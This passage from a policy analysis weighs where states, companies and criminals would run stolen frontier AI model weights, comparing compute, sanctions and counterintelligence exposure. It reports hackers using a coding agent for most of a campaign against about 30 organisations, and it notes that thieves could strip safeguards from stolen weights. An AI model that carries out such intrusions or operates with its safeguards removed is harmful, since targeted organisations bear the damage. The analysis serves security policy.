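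China would therefore probably run a stolen model at home. It could find a few thousand suitable chips for an important project, and its draft export controls, described in DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), suggest that it would not want its most sensitive models abroad. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026), China would ban all exports of AI models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. A stolen model trained on an intelligence service's reports would presumably fall into the same category.

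If China did need foreign capacity, it might prefer computing centres run by its own companies. AsiaOne reports that the draft promises simplified licensing for Chinese companies that operate such centres overseas. Evidence that Chinese intelligence agencies already rented foreign chips for secret work would count strongly against the prediction that they would use domestic servers. A chip shortage so bad that the agencies had to compete with Chinese companies for domestic capacity would also weaken that prediction.

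### North Korea and Iran

The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) relays a South Korean state think tank's findings on North Korea's AI hardware. The think tank named Nvidia's Tesla P100, a data center chip from 2016, along with an old gaming card and a phone chip. A P100 has at most 16 gigabytes of memory. One copy of the hypothetical two-trillion-weight stolen model needs 2,500 gigabytes, so North Korea would have to connect about 160 P100s just to hold it, and the model would run very slowly.

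North Korea may own better hardware than the think tank knows about. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reports large recent imports of electronics. North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, so it could easily afford the 16 Blackwell chips needed to run one copy of the model, which would cost roughly $690,000 at the price implied by INF Tech's cluster. The difficulty is getting the chips past the sanctions.

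If North Korea managed to smuggle in two modern servers, it could run one copy of a stolen model at home for a small unit. Otherwise it would probably rent servers abroad, because it has little left to lose from further sanctions. Data Center Dynamics' *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers* covered the danger of such renting for military AI in general in 2024. North Korea also has people abroad who could sign the rental contract. *Hidden Enablers*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes IT workers North Korea sends overseas under false identities to earn money and support its hackers.

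The best evidence of how North Korean spies run AI comes from the South Korean security company Genians. It spent months studying logs from servers that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, used to control its malware. The group had installed three programs for running freely available models on its own machines and linked one of them to a collection of documents. Genians found no sign that Kimsuky had trained a model.

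The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* explains that Kimsuky avoided commercial chatbots because their providers might notice and report what it was doing, and concludes that nobody else can see the group's models running. The second point is wrong, since Kimsuky was careless or unlucky enough to let Genians, a security company, learn about the models by reading the logs. Kimsuky evidently did not want an AI company watching it, but that is only weak evidence of what North Korea would risk with a stolen model, because losing a free one matters little.

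China is the most obvious place for North Korea to look for servers, but China might well copy the model. North Korea would probably accept that risk if it could not otherwise run the model. This judgement would change if there were proof that North Korea had modern AI servers at home, or if China offered it protected server capacity, although North Korea would have to trust that offer.

The inferences about Iran are weaker. Iran is under a US arms embargo, so the remote access rule covers it and a cautious operator would turn it away. Its experiences with Crypto AG and Turla might make it more careful than North Korea, and willing to run the model slowly on a few smuggled chips. Reliable figures on Iran's own AI chips would be a much better guide to its choice than these episodes.

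### Russia

Russia probably falls between China and North Korea. *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, describes Russia's AI infrastructure as "grey market", meaning that Russia buys restricted chips through unofficial channels. The report does not establish how many chips Russia has. A country of its size and wealth could presumably gather a few dozen for its intelligence services, which would be enough to run one or two copies of a stolen model.

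Russian intelligence has also learned from Turla's thefts how easily spies can lose valuable files on rented servers. Russia would probably keep a small, secret project at home. If it needed hundreds of copies, perhaps for a large hacking campaign, it would have to choose between using a foreign operator and running a much smaller campaign. If the Russian government turned out to control several thousand modern chips, it would run the copies at home.

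### An ally of the victim state

Even an ally of the United States might have reason to steal a model that it can pay to use, because it could lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, show how suddenly this can happen. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used of the two on 1 July.

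Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny it the GPS signal in a crisis. They recommend that countries without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access, use open models and share computing power. One could infer from the motive they describe that an ally might steal a model, but they don't suggest this, and no public evidence shows that any ally has tried.

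By one estimate, two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. The rest is still far more than a secret project would need, and most allies can buy American chips legally. An ally that only wanted insurance against another cutoff would not need to run the model. It could keep the file on a hard drive in a safe, where no server operator could find it.

An ally would also lose more from discovery than any other thief. It might lose access to American intelligence, weapons and future models, which are probably worth far more to it than one stolen copy. So it would almost certainly keep the model at home, if it stole one at all. The most likely exception is an ally whose security services already depend on foreign cloud companies, as Unit 8200 did when it ran out of storage. An ally would also be more tempted to steal a model, and to rent foreign servers to run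 it, if a cutoff lasted a year or more instead of less than three weeks.

### A company that steals with state tolerance

The six Chinese companies accused of distilling American models are the closest real example. CyberScoop reports that US agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. Such a company sells AI to the public and would want to benefit from a stolen model for as long as the model stayed ahead of its rivals. It may also need more chips than it can get at home. Chinese companies have already trained their own models on foreign operators' servers for that reason.

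Chinese developers have had little reason to fear Washington so far. In April, the White House promised to share information about distillation and help American companies coordinate against it. Lawfare was "underwhelmed" by these measures. Just Security, another publication on national security law, argues that American companies' own defences will not deter Chinese developers without government action. Beijing has also offered its companies some protection by warning of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

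That protection doesn't extend to foreign operators, so a Chinese company with a stolen model might be willing to rent servers abroad but unable to find anyone who would host it.

Apart from the criminal group, this company seems the most likely of the thieves compared here to accept exposure when it has a choice. It gains customers and revenue from extra capacity, and it does not bear all the diplomatic consequences if someone discovers the theft. American sanctions on the six companies for distillation could change its decision, especially if the sanctions cut them off from foreign customers and banks.

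Michael Kratsios, the White House science official, argued that distilled models might not keep their abilities as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, companies that depend on distillation will have more reason to steal the weights themselves.

### A criminal group

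Criminals would probably find it hard to steal a frontier model from its developer. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have security at or just below the level needed to keep out crime syndicates. A criminal group would more likely buy the weights from an insider or copy them from a state that had already stolen them.

A criminal group that stole the weights would have almost no chips of its own and very little reason to avoid using other people's. It might not even pay for them. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* that a hacker or group collected more than 50,000 passwords, tokens and keys from over 400 organisations. Criminals could use stolen keys like these to run a model on a victim's cloud account until someone noticed the bill.

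Counterintelligence risk would hardly affect a criminal group's decision to run a stolen model on foreign servers. The group would fear arrest, but it would have no diplomatic relations to protect and no state secrets to put into the model. Foreign spies who watched it would usually have little reason to interfere unless they wanted the model. Ordinary policing and server operators' payment checks are more likely to stop it. The group could also sell the weights without running them. North Korea is harder to classify because its hackers also steal for money, and some of them might run a stolen model more like a criminal group than an intelligence service.

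### Five uses of the same model

A state's decision also depends on what it wants to do with the model. These judgements are all inferences.

| Use | Time and capacity | What an outsider could learn from the server | State with very few chips | State with several thousand chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short evaluation | About a week, one copy | That someone has the model | Rent | Stay at home |
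| Cyber operations | Months, one copy or many | Targets and unknown software flaws | Perhaps rent | Stay at home |
| Analysis of secret documents | Years, a few copies | The documents | Refuse to rent, and use a free model at home | Stay at home |
| Training a successor on the model's answers | Weeks to produce the answers, longer to train | What the successor is for | Rent to produce the answers | Produce the answers at home, perhaps train abroad |
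| Public service | Years, many copies | Users' questions | Lacks the money or the operators | Perhaps rent |

Suppose a state has no chips that can run the stolen model. In the invented units used earlier, the risk and precautions for a week's test abroad total only 2, so the state should rent foreign servers if the test is worth more than that. Now suppose the same state wants to analyse its secret reports for a year. The chance of discovery is again 41 percent, but the loss might double to 200 because an outsider would get the reports too. The expected loss is therefore 82, and precautions add 5, so the state should rent only if the analysis is worth more than 87.

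The second calculation may still overstate the benefit of renting. A free model run at home can summarise and translate documents fairly well, so the risk is justified only if the stolen model does these tasks enough better. Kimsuky had already linked documents to a free model. Some of these documents may have been stolen, and losing those would hurt North Korea less than losing its own secrets.

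A stolen model's advantage over a free one is larger for hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government test from July 2026 of Kimi K3, Moonshot's freely available model. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20 on average. It broke all the way through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison is less relevant to ordinary users than to a thief, who could also remove them.

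A state might risk exposure for this advantage. In 2025, Anthropic found that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. The hackers used it even though an American company ran it and could read everything they asked. But they risked only some accounts and one campaign. If they had been running stolen weights, discovery would have revealed a much more serious theft.

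Hacking also doesn't always take many chips. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that a full attempt on its simulated network cost about £65. A state with one or two suitable servers could run a small campaign from home and would need to rent more only if it wanted to attack many targets at once.

Training a successor on the stolen model's answers is easier to split between locations. DeepSeek reportedly used about 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train R1. One copy of a stolen model, serving 100 users at once at 50 tokens a second each, would produce that many in about 15 days. A state could generate the answers on a couple of servers, then delete the weights from them. Training the successor would take far more chips, but those chips would not need to hold the stolen weights.

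The successor would also be safer to run abroad because tests that compare weights would not link it to the original, although tests of its answers might. The thief would have to accept a somewhat weaker model and worry about any trap the developer had built into the original to spoil copies, which was the purpose of the Anthropic routine that Lohn mentions.

Keeping a public service on servers at home would not hide the stolen model, because the developer could become a customer and ask it as many questions as its tests required. Foreign servers would therefore add little to the risk that the developer recognizes the model, though the server operator could still shut the service down or someone could copy the weights.

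### Disagreements within the thief state

An intelligence agency, a military unit and a private company in the same country might all want the model and judge the risks differently, although this section has so far treated each state as a single decision-maker. The agency may care most about protecting its access to the developer's network, while the company would rather reach customers quickly. A minister responsible for relations with Washington may prefer that neither of them had the model.

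Chinese companies have acted against their government's preferences before. Lohn notes that they smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of American chips despite restrictions from both Beijing and Washington. Beijing wanted them to buy domestic hardware even if this caused shortages, but they preferred hardware that worked better. A company with a stolen model might similarly rent foreign servers that an intelligence agency would consider too dangerous.

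Beijing and its AI companies may also disagree about sending models abroad. According to AsiaOne, Chinese authorities talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July 2026 about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that by October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. The government therefore has some control over companies that want to operate legally, but it would have less over a company that had stolen a model without telling officials.

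Contractors could make this even harder. The FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a group whose products helped other hackers disguise their locations. If a contractor like this obtained a stolen model, it might offer the model to several customers, each with its own standards of secrecy.

The chance that somebody takes the risk grows quickly as the file spreads. If five organisations have copies and each independently has a 20 percent chance of running one on a foreign server, the chance that at least one does so is

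1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent.

If several organisations run the stolen model, the least cautious one could expose the theft for all of them. An intelligence agency that understood this would try to keep the weights to itself and give companies only the model's answers. But a government that had stolen the model to help its industry might overrule the agency, and a company that had stolen it first would not need the agency's permission.
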